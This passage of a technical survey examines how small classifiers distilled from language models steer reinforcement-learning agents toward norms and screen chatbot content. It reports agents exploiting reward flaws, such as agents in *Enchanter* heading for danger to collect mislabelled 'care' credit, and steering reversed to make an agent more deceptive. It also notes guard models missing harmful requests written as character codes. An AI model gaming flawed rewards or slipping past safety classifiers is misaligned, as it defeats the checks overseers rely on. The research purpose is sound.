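ONI's closest experiment to a test of norms used two opposed goals, "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold". Zheng and colleagues removed the game's own reward and changed the teacher's prompt, including its example labels, to match each goal. One resulting agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat. The text attributes this result to the lookup table, but a figure label attributes it to the classifier. The method that adds up words produced two nearly identical agents. The two goals share most of their vocabulary, and adding up words does not capture which activity is forbidden. A student model for norms has to make this distinction, since so many norms are prohibitions.

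Still, ONI's agents weren't learning a prohibition in the full sense. The prompt puts unhelpful, neutral and lukewarm messages in one category, which earns 0, so the gold collector got the same reward for killing a monster as for bumping into a closed door. Because it had no other reward, this was enough to steer it away from killing monsters. If killing monsters had earned points from another source, a reward of 0 would not have discouraged it, so a norm critic has to subtract reward for violations.

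Motif has the same limitation, as its agents' treatment of their pet shows. The agent starts the game with a pet that can help it kill monsters. Agents trained on the game score killed the pet 99.4% of the time, because killing it earns points and because it may take kills that the agent could have scored. Agents trained only on Motif's reward killed it 33.4% of the time (±25 percentage points), although the prompt doesn't mention pets. Klissarov and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward reflects human intuition. That may be partly right, but these agents also weren't rewarded for the points that killing the pet earns.

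The student had learned to score messages about kicking the kitten among its lowest. But the reward formula replaces every below-median score with 0, so these low scores never reached the agent. Klissarov and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for less noise. When the prompt favored combat and made no exception for pets, a message asking the player to confirm an attack on the little dog was among those that rose most in the student's ranking.

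The count N would also have to go. If the household robot's penalty shrank in the same way, three steps through the bedroom would cost

0.1 × (1 + 1/8 + 1/27) ≈ 0.116

instead of 0.30. The shortcut saves 0.25, so the robot would take it. But the count also keeps NetHack agents exploring, and removing it can expose other weaknesses. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* replaces it with a prompt that asks the teacher to compare sequences of events and avoid repetition. This worked about as well as the count when the labels came from the agent's current behavior. With labels collected in advance, performance collapsed. A norm penalty doesn't have to drive exploration, so it may be less fragile, but Motif's success with a frozen student is weak evidence that other frozen students will hold up.

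### Common sense at traffic lights

*C2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies Motif's method to a problem where bad behavior could hurt people. Its agents control traffic lights in simulations of road networks from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. The usual reward counts vehicles waiting and passing through, but leaves out much of what people would call good traffic, such as smooth flow and safe distances.

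A program describes each junction in a fixed format with units: the signal phase, queues, delays, hard braking, the risk of a car running a red light, and the time to collision (how soon a car would hit the one in front at current speeds). A language model compares pairs of descriptions and picks the one with better traffic. Chen and colleagues favor pairs that differ in congestion and safety, and discard ties. They then train a student with the pairwise loss, freeze it, and make no language-model calls during reinforcement learning.

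The main addition is a mask that switches the learned reward off in unsafe regions. The mask m is 1 if the time to collision is long enough (at its tenth percentile, so that the most dangerous cars count), the car nearest the stop line isn't braking or accelerating too hard, and there is no red-light risk. Otherwise it is 0. The reward is

R = T + w · m · f − κ · (1 − m)

where T is the usual traffic reward, f the student's score, w a weight that the program raises gradually, and κ a fixed penalty for an unsafe state. However pleasant the traffic looks to the student, it can't earn a bonus while any of the three warning signs is present. Removing the mask noticeably worsened both collision times and hard braking.

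For norms, this suggests that a designer could write a rule for the dangers that sensors can measure and leave the vaguer preferences to the student. The student's missed violations would then do less damage where the stakes are highest. However, the rule only covers dangers that somebody thought of, and the sleeping person in the bedroom is the sort of case a designer is likely to miss.

Before combining the three parts of R, the program subtracts each part's running average, divides by its running spread and clips extreme values. Dividing by the spread cancels κ, because doubling the penalty also doubles its spread. The effective penalty depends instead on how rare unsafe states are. Each unsafe step scores about −10 before clipping if such steps make up 1% of the total, but only −2 if they make up 20%. A policy that breaks the rule more often would therefore be penalized less for each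 violation. In a norm reward, λ is supposed to set the size of the penalty, so the penalty should not be normalized this way.

With the learned reward, average travel time fell by 8% to 10% in Jinan and Hangzhou and by about 7% in New York. A student trained on Jinan also cut travel time in Hangzhou from 72.5 to 68.9 without new labels, and relabelling 1% of the preferences lowered it to 67.3.

These gains came from a student that was far from a perfect copy of its teacher. Its agreement with the language model's preferences, measured as the area under the curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking), was 0.78. Agreement fell to 0.67 when the student was given only the numbers, and to 0.60 when the fields were shuffled or the units removed. Travel times were worse in both cases. A moderately accurate student can evidently improve average traffic, where errors in opposite directions can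 cancel out. Errors matter more for norm violations, because a policy can learn to repeat the particular violations that its student misses.

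## Small moral classifiers steering agents in text adventure games

Text adventure games make it easy to count the violations that a norm classifier misses. The player reads a description of a scene and types a command such as "take lamp", and researchers can label the harmful acts in a game before any agent plays it. In the two main experiments of this kind, from 2021 and 2026, researchers trained small classifiers on human labels rather than on a language model's judgments. Both experiments also included an oracle, a critic that uses the game's own labels and so makes no mistakes by the game's standard. The gap between the classifier's results and the oracle's shows the effect of the classifier's errors.

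### A conscience that reads only the command

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark built from 25 games by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. Graduate students and computer science undergraduates spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking the morally significant events. Each harmful event has a severity of 1 (trespassing, lying), 2 (theft, injury) or 3 (killing a person). An agent's immorality score is the total severity of the harm it does to others in one episode. The games do little to discourage harm, and 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert playthroughs were immoral.

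The agent chooses among commands that a small language model proposes. For each command a in context c it estimates a Q-value, Q(c, a), which is the total future reward it expects after that command. It then picks a command at random, with probability proportional to e raised to the power Q. The artificial conscience changes the Q-value:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[ f(a) > τ ]

Here f(a) is the classifier's score for how immoral the command is, and τ is a threshold, set at 0.39. The bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The penalty γ is 10, which divides the odds of a command that exceeds the threshold by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and so effectively bans it.

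The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned on human judgments collected for *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Crowd workers wrote short scenarios in which the narrator does something that either is or isn't clearly wrong, and other workers checked the labels. Longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person posting was at fault. The classifier got 90.4% of the ordinary test questions right. On a harder set, filtered to remove superficial clues, it got 63.4%, where guessing gets 50%.

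In the games, the classifier received even less context, only the word "I", the command and a full stop, so "I take lamp." gets the same score in the player's own house as in a stranger's. Its area under the curve was 0.725 on commands proposed along the expert playthroughs. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold to flag 10% of acceptable commands. If the scores of acceptable and harmful commands follow bell curves of equal width, the classifier would catch only about a third of the harmful ones at that threshold.

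### How far a perfect critic would go

The table gives averages over all 25 games, with the agent starting from five different points in each.

| Critic | How the verdict is used | Immorality | Game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier | Penalty on the action's value | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Oracle | Penalty on the action's value | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Classifier | Penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
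| Oracle | Penalty in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Classifier, no threshold | Penalty on the action's value | 2.42 | 3.08% |

The classifier cut immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its table.) With the same agent and penalty, the oracle cut immorality by 96%, so the weak classifier achieved about two-fifths of the reduction a perfect one could have. In three of the 25 games, the agent behaved worse with the classifier than without it.

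Steering reduced the agents' progress only slightly, but this offers limited reassurance because no agent completed even 4% of the games on average. The expert playthroughs have an immorality score of 14.12 because finishing these games involves some harm. A more capable agent would face more situations where earning points conflicts with the norm.

The oracle is also perfect only by the benchmark's standard. The students labelled each event without considering what had happened earlier in the game, so breaking into a house is always labelled bad. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed crowd workers 210 labelled moments, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers agreed with the benchmark on whether the act was good or bad only 67% of the time. An agent that scores 0.13 may still do things many people would object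 to and avoid things they would accept.

### Penalizing the choice or the reward

The household robot's formula subtracts the norm penalty from the reward, which is a form of reward shaping. The artificial conscience uses policy shaping, which changes an action's value at the moment of choice. Hendrycks and colleagues tried both, and their reward-shaping version subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every flagged action.

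With the oracle's perfect verdicts, reward shaping left almost ten times as much immorality as policy shaping did (1.26 against 0.13). One likely reason is that an agent has to commit a violation and receive the penalty, perhaps many times, before its Q-values reflect it. Policy shaping works from the first step, and the agent with the classifier behaved better than the one without it throughout training. The other likely reason is that the penalty was small. A theft that earns five points still nets 4.5 after the 0.5 penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the penalty's size.

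With the classifier, the two methods' results were much closer (2.15 and 1.90). Neither method can correct for a violation that the classifier misses, even with a larger penalty.

One advantage of reward shaping is that the critic scores an action after it is taken, so the score can reflect the consequences. Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, object to scoring each action on its own because this ignores the moral value of the states the action leads to. Policy shaping needs the critic at every decision, even after training, which favors a small, fast model.

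### Why a threshold beats the raw probability

The agent in the last row of the table had a penalty of γ · f(a), with no threshold. It made less progress and did more harm than the agent with the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to noise in the classifier's scores.

The threshold removes meaningless differences among low scores and widens the gap between harmless and harmful commands. Suppose the agent is choosing among two harmless commands, which score 0.05 and 0.30, and a harmful one, which scores 0.45. With the threshold, the penalties are 0, 0 and 10. Without it, they are 0.5, 3 and 4.5, which makes the second harmless command 12 times less likely relative to the first, but the harmful command only 4.5 times less likely relative to the second harmless one.

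Soft labels affect what the student learns, but a student trained on them may well also need a threshold, which affects how the policy uses the score. But any violation scoring just under 0.39 then goes unpenalized, and a policy that searches hard for reward will tend to find such violations.

The threshold also gives trespassing the same penalty as murder. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a second model that might handle severity better. It was trained to predict which of two scenarios is more pleasant, using the same pairwise loss as Motif's student. It performed worse overall than the yes-or-no classifier, with an area under the curve of 0.594 and an immorality score of 2.44. But for the most severe acts, its immorality score was 0.040, compared with 0.054 for the yes-or-no classifier. Such acts were rare, so this is weak evidence that a model trained on comparisons learns something about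 severity that yes-or-no labels leave out.

### Distilling the judgments into the list of options

Ammanabrolu and colleagues used Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter language model trained on 1.7 million human moral judgments, as the teacher. They considered it infeasible to query a model of that size at every step, so they had Delphi score a fixed collection of transcripts from other games and trained a 117-million-parameter student on the scored transcripts.

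This student doesn't score actions. It proposes the commands that the agent chooses among, and its training loss for one command in the transcripts is, up to a constant,

loss = (1 − P(bad | c, a)) · L(c, a)

where L is the ordinary loss for predicting the command that the player entered, and P(bad | c, a) is Delphi's probability that the command is bad in that context. If Delphi is certain that a command is bad, the weight is zero and the student learns nothing from that example. Harmful commands therefore become less likely to reach the agent's list, and the reward stays as it was.

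The resulting agent scored 1.26 on a count of harmful events that ignores severity, compared with 1.48 for the agent with the RoBERTa conscience. It also completed slightly more of the games (3.76% against 3.39%). Some of the extra progress probably comes from the larger set of transcripts, since a version of the RoBERTa agent trained on the same transcripts reached 3.62%, though with much more harm (2.16).

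Ammanabrolu and colleagues added a second safeguard by using the verdicts of a smaller moral model, with less than a billion parameters, to shape the agent's reward. Harm rose to 1.53 and completion fell to 2.45%, so for this agent a penalty from a small, imperfect model was worse than no penalty. Using the same model for policy shaping did much less damage, with harm at 1.33 and completion at 3.54%. Policy shaping with the benchmark's own labels instead of the model's verdicts reduced harm to 0.45, so the model's mistakes were a large part of the problem.

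### Steering an agent after training

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, apply the classifiers only when the agent plays, without changing its training. They use MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player picks from a menu, and each option has labels for violations such as deception, killing and trespassing.

The researchers trained one agent for each of ten games to maximize points and nothing else. They then fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small and efficient language model, into a separate classifier for each type of violation. Unlike the RoBERTa conscience, these classifiers read the scene as well as the action. Crowd workers had labelled the training scenes, which came from other games. The study scored the agents with labels it describes as the combined annotations of a set of experts.

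The final policy is a mixture:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

P_agent is the trained agent's probability of choosing option a. P_classifier is a second probability distribution over the same options, and it favors those to which the classifier assigns a lower probability of being a violation. The weight α ranges from 0 (the agent alone) to 1 (the classifier alone).

A mixture can't ban anything unless α is 1. If the household robot would enter the bedroom with probability 0.9, and the classifier's probability for that option is 0.02, then α = 0.5 gives

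0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46

Violations in the next table are relative to an agent that picks options at random, and points are a percentage of those available.

| Agent | Violations | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 162 | 29.7 |
| Classifier mixed in, α = 0.2 | 106 | 19.2 |
| Classifier mixed in, α = 0.5 | 100 | 15.6 |
| Classifier alone, α = 1 | 95 | 11.9 |
| Oracle | 82 | 13.1 |
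| Trained with a classifier penalty | 106 | 27.7 |
| Random choice | 100 | 12.0 |

Full steering reduces violations from 162 to 95, but it also reduces points from 29.7 to 11.9, the level of the random agent. At α = 1, nothing in the policy favors points. The oracle also earned few points, so most of the loss comes from ignoring the game's rewards rather than from the classifier's mistakes.

The average of 95 understates the classifiers' effect because it counts all ten types of violation, while each steered agent targeted only one. The agent steered away from deception cut its deception score from 142 to 65, and the agent steered away from killing cut its killing score from 162 to 50. The oracle reached 34 for deception and 30 for killing.

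Even so, the agent trained with a penalty seems to offer the better trade-off. Its training used the same kind of thresholded penalty as in Jiminy Cricket. It committed about as many violations as the mixture with α = 0.2 but earned 27.7 points instead of 19.2. The comparison isn't exact, because the penalty covered all types of harm at once. The mixture may earn fewer points because one decision in five comes from a classifier that doesn't take points into account, so the chance that ten decisions in a row all come from the mixture's trained agent is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. A thresholded penalty affects only the options it flags, and an agent that trains with it can learn a route to the points that avoids those options.

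The mixture lets a designer change α or swap in a classifier for a different norm without retraining the agent. It also lets someone undo the agent's earlier training. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the sign to steer the penalty-trained agent toward deception, its deception score rose from 98 to 162 at α = 0.8.

Steering away from one violation can also increase another. When killing and physical harm fell, deception and spying tended to rise, and vice versa, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games' menus. Similarly, a robot fetching medicine from a bedroom, if penalized only for entering, might learn to shout until the sleeper brings the medicine out.

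### Accurate classifiers with frequent false alarms

Across all label types, the classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy and 89.6% recall (the share of actual violations caught). Because violations are rare, the classifiers still raised many false alarms. The extended version of the study, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), reports nearly 100 examples of trespassing against almost 20,000 acceptable choices. With 96.6% recall and 93.5% accuracy, the trespassing classifier would catch about 97 trespasses and raise about 1,300 false alarms, so only 7% of its alarms would be right. For unfair treatment, where accuracy was 67%, close to 1% of alarms were right. Steering also fell furthest short of the oracle on unfair treatment (90 against 23).

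Much of this comes from the training data, which contained equal numbers of violations and acceptable choices. This balance helps the student learn what rare violations look like, but it also makes the student overestimate how likely they are. If the true ratio is 1 to 200, the student overstates the odds of a violation by a factor of 200, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to an actual probability of about 4%.

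The overstatement hardly affects the mixture because it adds roughly the same amount to every option's score, and turning the scores into probabilities cancels anything that all options share. This may be why classifiers with so many false alarms could still steer the agents. Mujtaba and colleagues chose to favor recall, and they argue in the extended version that false alarms carry little risk in these games because they mostly make the agent more cautious.

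In a reward penalty, false alarms add up over a route instead of cancelling. Suppose the household robot's student had the error rates of the trespassing classifier, with the penalty λ at 0.1. The three violations on the bedroom route would lower its reward by 3 × 0.1 × 0.966 = 0.29 on average. The corridor route has 28 more acceptable steps, and false alarms on those would lower its reward by 28 × 0.1 × 0.065 = 0.18. The bedroom route also saves 0.25 in time, so it would come out 0.14 ahead, and the robot would go back to walking past the sleeper even though the student catches 97% of violations.

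Raising λ to 0.25 would just restore the corridor's lead, but raising the student's threshold is the better first step. Doing so requires measuring the student's performance on a test set where violations occur at their natural frequency, since overall accuracy on a balanced set can't replace that measurement.

The test figures also provide little evidence of how well the classifiers judge borderline cases. Mujtaba and colleagues discarded training records on which the crowd workers didn't reach consensus. The dataset behind the RoBERTa conscience likewise excludes scenarios with low agreement, and includes a Reddit post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. This filtering removes mislabelled examples, but it also removes borderline cases, and a student that never trains on those has to guess at them.

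A small classifier's uncertainty may not reveal which cases are ambiguous. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gathered about 1,000 scenarios on which Reddit users were split, and tested whether models' uncertainty could distinguish them from clear ones. RoBERTa-large had an area under the curve of 0.69, and two other models scored 0.58 and 0.56. A team that distills a language model can at least keep borderline cases in its training data, since the teacher will label any scenario.

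### When a language model writes the labels

Sagar (2026), in *Patronus*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, shows what can go wrong with those verdicts. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, relabelled the marked events in five of the Jiminy Cricket games. The labels follow Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into five virtues (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), each paired with a vice. There is no student. The program looks up the stored label for each action and adjusts its value:

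Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · Σ wᵢ · (viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

Each vice and virtue term is 1 if its label applies and 0 if not, wᵢ is the weight of foundation i, and γ is again 10. Unlike the RoBERTa conscience, this formula also raises the value of virtuous actions.

Qwen labelled every event three times, and the program took the majority label. The three runs agreed closely, with coefficients between 0.85 and 0.995, where 1 is perfect agreement. But when Sagar checked 150 of the labels by hand, 70.7% were fully right and 19.3% were entirely wrong. This is one person's opinion, but it shows that asking the same model several times can reveal inconsistent labels without catching mistakes the model makes every time.

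One such mistake occurred in the game *Enchanter*, where a player who tries to walk into a dangerous area gets a warning, for example that there could be quicksand. Qwen labelled the warning as care, and the formula credited that care to the agent. With all five weights at 0.2, the label adds 2 to the value of the command, which multiplies the odds of choosing it by about seven. The agents collected care by heading for danger, exploiting an error that was already in Qwen's labels rather than one introduced by a student model. One agent did this far more than the rest. When Sagar left *Enchanter* out, the virtue scores of all the agents fell to almost nothing.

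The labels record what kind of wrong an action is, so a designer can change the weights without querying the teacher again. Sagar tried weights based on surveys of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. The agent with the liberal weights, which put the most emphasis on care, did the least harm (0.79, against 0.88 with the conservative weights). The weights for most of the other foundations applied to few labels, because harm made up 63.5% of all the labels and several virtues hardly ever appeared.

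Without *Enchanter*, the agent with equal weights still had the lowest vice score per percent of the game completed, at 0.02, against 0.06 for an agent with no conscience and 0.07 for one with the RoBERTa classifier. However, Sagar's experiment used Qwen's labels both to steer this agent and to grade it, so a harm that those labels missed was neither penalized in training nor counted in the final score. The original experiment trained the classifier on judgments from crowd workers and Reddit users but graded the agent with the students' labels, so a harm that the classifier missed still counted against the agent.

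## How much accuracy a small safety classifier loses, and where

The text-game experiments can't show how much accuracy distillation loses, because most of their classifiers were trained on human judgments. Measuring that loss requires training a student model on a teacher model's verdicts and testing both on the same cases. The most direct measurements come from guard models, which screen chatbot conversations for harmful requests and answers. Guard models judge safety rather than social norms, but the task has the same form.

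### A student that outscored its teacher

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, distilled Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, into DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 435 million. The student's loss for one conversation is

loss = (1 − λ) · D(p ‖ q) + λ · B(c, q)

Here p is the teacher's probability that the conversation is harmful, q is the student's, and c is the dataset's label. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and B is binary cross-entropy. Minimizing this sum is equivalent to training on the weighted average (1 − λ)·p + λ·c. Lee, Seong and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and rounded the teacher's probabilities to 0 or 1. The student's target is therefore 0 or 1 where the teacher and the dataset agree, and 0.5 where they disagree.

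The dataset had too little variety in its harmful requests, and students trained on it alone tended to overfit. Lee, Seong and colleagues had a small language model write 100,000 more harmful requests, and had other models write a refusal and a harmful answer to each. The teacher labelled each request alone, with the refusal, and with the harmful answer, giving 300,000 new examples. The teacher's output serves as both p and c for these examples, so nothing corrects its mistakes on them.

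The table gives averages over four public benchmarks. F1 combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the scores separate harmful from harmless cases across all thresholds.

| Model | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.705 | 0.767 |
| Student, original data only | 435 million | 0.727 | 0.796 |
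| Student, with extra examples | 435 million | 0.736 | 0.836 |
| Smaller student, with extra examples | 184 million | 0.709 | 0.809 |
| Smaller student, with extra examples | 142 million | 0.678 | 0.795 |
| Smallest student, with extra examples | 71 million | 0.644 | 0.759 |

(The paper prints two slightly different sets of scores for the teacher. These come from the set that matches its cost comparison.)

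The largest student beat its teacher on average, but its F1 was lower on OpenAI's moderation benchmark (0.724 against 0.788) and slightly lower on HarmBench. It did much better than the teacher on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, though it had trained on other examples from WildGuardMix. The experiment shows that training on a teacher's verdicts and labelled data can produce a better classifier than the teacher. It doesn't show that the student copied the teacher's judgments without loss, because Lee, Seong and colleagues didn't report how often the two agreed.

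The extra examples raised AUPRC by 0.04 but F1 by only 0.008, which is about as much as F1 varied between runs. The examples improved the ranking of cases more than the verdicts at a fixed threshold.

Processing the WildGuardMix test set cost $0.022 with the student and $0.083 with the teacher, and the student took a quarter of the time per token. The cost fell only about fourfold, even though the student needs less than 1% of the teacher's arithmetic. That saving is also far smaller than the savings calculated earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, because the teacher here, an 8-billion-parameter guard, is already cheap to run.

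### A recipe for ordinary processors

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, wanted a guard that runs without a graphics processor. They chose the teacher by testing candidates on a labelled benchmark. Llama Guard 3 8B won, with a macro-F1 of 0.517 and a false-alarm rate of 6.8% on harmless prompts. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over seven categories of harm, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Their hardware couldn't run larger candidates efficiently, so nobody knows whether a stronger teacher would have produced better students.

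The teacher labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets in roughly eight hours. The students ranged from a word-count model (logistic regression on fragments of text) to a language model with half a billion parameters. The test set had 6,361 prompts, including 600 harmless ones, many of which looked like violations.

| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, reference prompts | Macro-F1, adversarial prompts | False alarms | Time per prompt |
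|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% | not measured |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| Word-count model | – | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% | 1 ms |
| BiLSTM | 4 million | 0.439 | 0.477 | 20.3% | 1.3 ms |
| TextCNN | 4 million | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% | 0.4 ms |

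The times are for a six-core desktop processor. Qwen2.5's time is for a compressed version, which scored only 0.467 on the reference prompts.

The students scored 0.03 to 0.12 lower than the teacher in macro-F1 on the reference prompts, though the better students' uncertainty ranges overlap with the teacher's. On the adversarial prompts, the two encoders (DistilBERT and MiniLM) matched the teacher. The clearest loss was in false alarms. Of the students, only Qwen2.5 kept them near the teacher's level, while the smallest models flagged a fifth or more of the harmless prompts. Choosing a student by macro-F1 is risky because the word-count model came closest to the teacher on the reference prompts, all of which are harmful, but had the highest false-alarm rate of all.

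On the simpler question of whether to block a prompt at all, the teacher caught 73.6% of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5 70.8% and DistilBERT 77.1%. But DistilBERT also raised twice as many false alarms as the teacher, so its higher catch rate doesn't show that it is more accurate. Every model used a threshold of 0.5, and a fair comparison would set each model's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate.

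Giving extra weight to rare categories during training mattered more than any other choice that da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested. Without it, TextCNN caught 26.0% of harmful prompts instead of 48.7%. It also raised fewer false alarms, because it labeled almost everything safe. A norm student would be prone to the same error.

The next table gives F1 by category on the reference prompts.

| Category | Teacher | Qwen2.5 | DistilBERT |
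|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sexual content | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Self-harm | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Hate and defamation | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Harmful advice | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sensitive information | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Nonviolent crime | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Harmful advice is probably the category most like a norm judgment, because medical or financial advice often looks innocent until the reader knows who will act on it. On the full benchmark, every model's F1 for this category was only about 0.20. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute the low scores to the category's definition, because a 4-million-parameter network and an 8-billion-parameter teacher failed in the same way. They may be right, but the small networks were trained on the teacher's labels, so they could also have inherited its errors. This experiment can't separate the two explanations.

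### Why the teacher must not label the test set

The test labels came from the people who built the benchmarks, not from Llama Guard. If Llama Guard had supplied them, it would have scored 100%. The 1,520 harmful prompts it missed would have counted as safe, and any student that also missed them would have received credit. DistilBERT caught 4,442 harmful prompts and Llama Guard caught 4,241, so at least 201 of DistilBERT's correct verdicts would have counted as false alarms.

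A teacher-labelled test measures agreement, which is the right measure of imitation error but hides inherited error completely. Let t be the teacher's accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts and a the student's agreement with the teacher. The student's own accuracy can then lie anywhere from

t − (1 − a) to t + (1 − a)

depending on whether it departs from the teacher where the teacher is right or where it is wrong. With a teacher that is right 90% of the time and a student that agrees with it 95% of the time, the student's accuracy could be anything from 85% to 95%. If it departs equally often in both situations, its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%.

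Experiments on language models that write text support treating a student's agreement with its teacher separately from its performance. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites earlier findings that an accurate student need not agree closely with its teacher.

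HarmAug found that neither Llama Guard 3 nor the student distilled from it could reliably recognize harmful requests written as numerical character codes. If Llama Guard 3 had labeled a test set of these requests, the student could have scored well by missing the same ones, and their agreement would have hidden the weakness.

Independent labels are harder to get for norms, because someone has to collect human judgments and decide how to handle disagreement. Mapping the benchmarks' categories to the seven in the recipe raises the same problem on a smaller scale, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues never checked the mapping against human judgment.

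### Why errors gather at the norm boundary

An average over a whole test set mixes easy cases with hard ones. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a small guard for text and images that was wrong on 17.2% of cases overall, but on only 5.5% of the half where it was most confident. This implies that it was wrong on 28.9% of the other half, which contained about five-sixths of its mistakes. Deferral, which sends doubtful cases to the teacher, relies on this pattern. The guard was less confident about images than about text, however, so some of its doubt probably concerned what a picture showed rather than a morally ambiguous case.

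One reason for the concentration is a shortage of borderline examples. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's language-model team, gave its Qwen3Guard models a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. Such cases were scarce in both the human-labelled and the synthetic data, so the team trained a strict classifier and a lenient one on half the data, ran both on the other half, and marked a case as controversial when their verdicts conflicted. This at least keeps borderline cases in the training set, unlike Mujtaba and colleagues' filtering.

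Qwen's results also show that benchmarks differ in where they separate safe from unsafe content. When the 4-billion-parameter model's "controversial" verdicts counted as unsafe, its F1 was 90.8% on the Aegis benchmark and 69.5% on ToxicChat. When they counted as safe, its F1 was 76.3% on Aegis and 82.8% on ToxicChat. A student's measured accuracy on borderline content can therefore depend on which benchmark's labels are used.

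A student can also miss a detail that changes the verdict in a borderline case. The household robot's training data might contain thousands of descriptions in which someone is asleep and entering is a breach, but only a handful in which the sleeper has asked to be woken. A student can then get a very low average loss by predicting a breach whenever the word "asleep" appears. Training on pairs that look alike but have opposite labels can partly fix this. Qwen did this for safety, pairing a request for instructions to make a bomb with one for instructions to make a cake. For norms, both descriptions would need to have the same sleeper and bedroom, with only one including the request to be woken.

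In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) rewrote 4,745 hateful posts as reasonable-sounding arguments for the same hostile conclusions, without the obvious hateful words. Three small encoder classifiers caught an average of 57.3% of the original posts and 16.8% of the rewritten ones. GPT5-mini, a general-purpose language model, fell from 91.6% to 70.4%. Size alone doesn't prevent a large drop, since DeepSeek-V3.1, which is much larger than the small classifiers, fell from 83.0% to 35.7%. The small classifiers were not distilled from GPT5-mini, so the gap between their results and its results isn't a distillation loss. The main test also didn't measure false alarms.

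Qwen3-4B's detection rate on the subtlest version of the posts rose from 23.0% to 92.4% when Su and colleagues added the unstated premise that led to the hostile conclusion. Some of this gain probably comes from the premise stating the hostility outright. Still, the result suggests that a norm student could do better if its input spelled out the relevant implications, such as whether the sleeper would object, so that a small network didn't have to infer them.

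### When the teacher changes its mind

The labels used to train the student are also least reliable at the boundary. According to earlier evaluations summarized in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), language models match human preferences in clear cases but become uncertain or exaggerate human biases in complex ones.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than asking the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view, with the same events, changed 24.3%. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% on a smaller sample. Verdicts that the other person was at fault were stable, with 8.9% changing across all the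 rewrites. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were much less so: the paper gives 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another.

Repeating a question doesn't reveal all of this instability. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the posts, yet a change in point of view altered 17.2% of its verdicts. A team checking how stable a teacher's verdict is should therefore reword the case as well as repeat the question. These models are old, and newer ones may be more stable.

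Llama Guard 3 8B, the teacher in both distillation experiments, has the same weakness. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase chatbot responses without changing their meaning. When Llama Guard had originally given a response a safety score between 0.25 and 0.75, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict 83.33% of the time. For responses it had confidently called safe, the figure was 0.25%. But it was 50% for those it had confidently called unsafe, so instability isn't confined to cases where the score shows doubt. (Figures as round as 50% and 83.33% may also come from small groups.)

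An unstable teacher limits how closely any student can agree with it. If the teacher answers "breach" for 80% of the rewordings of one case, two of its own answers agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Low agreement between student and teacher on borderline cases may therefore be due as much to the teacher's instability as to the student's errors.

### Hard labels against soft labels

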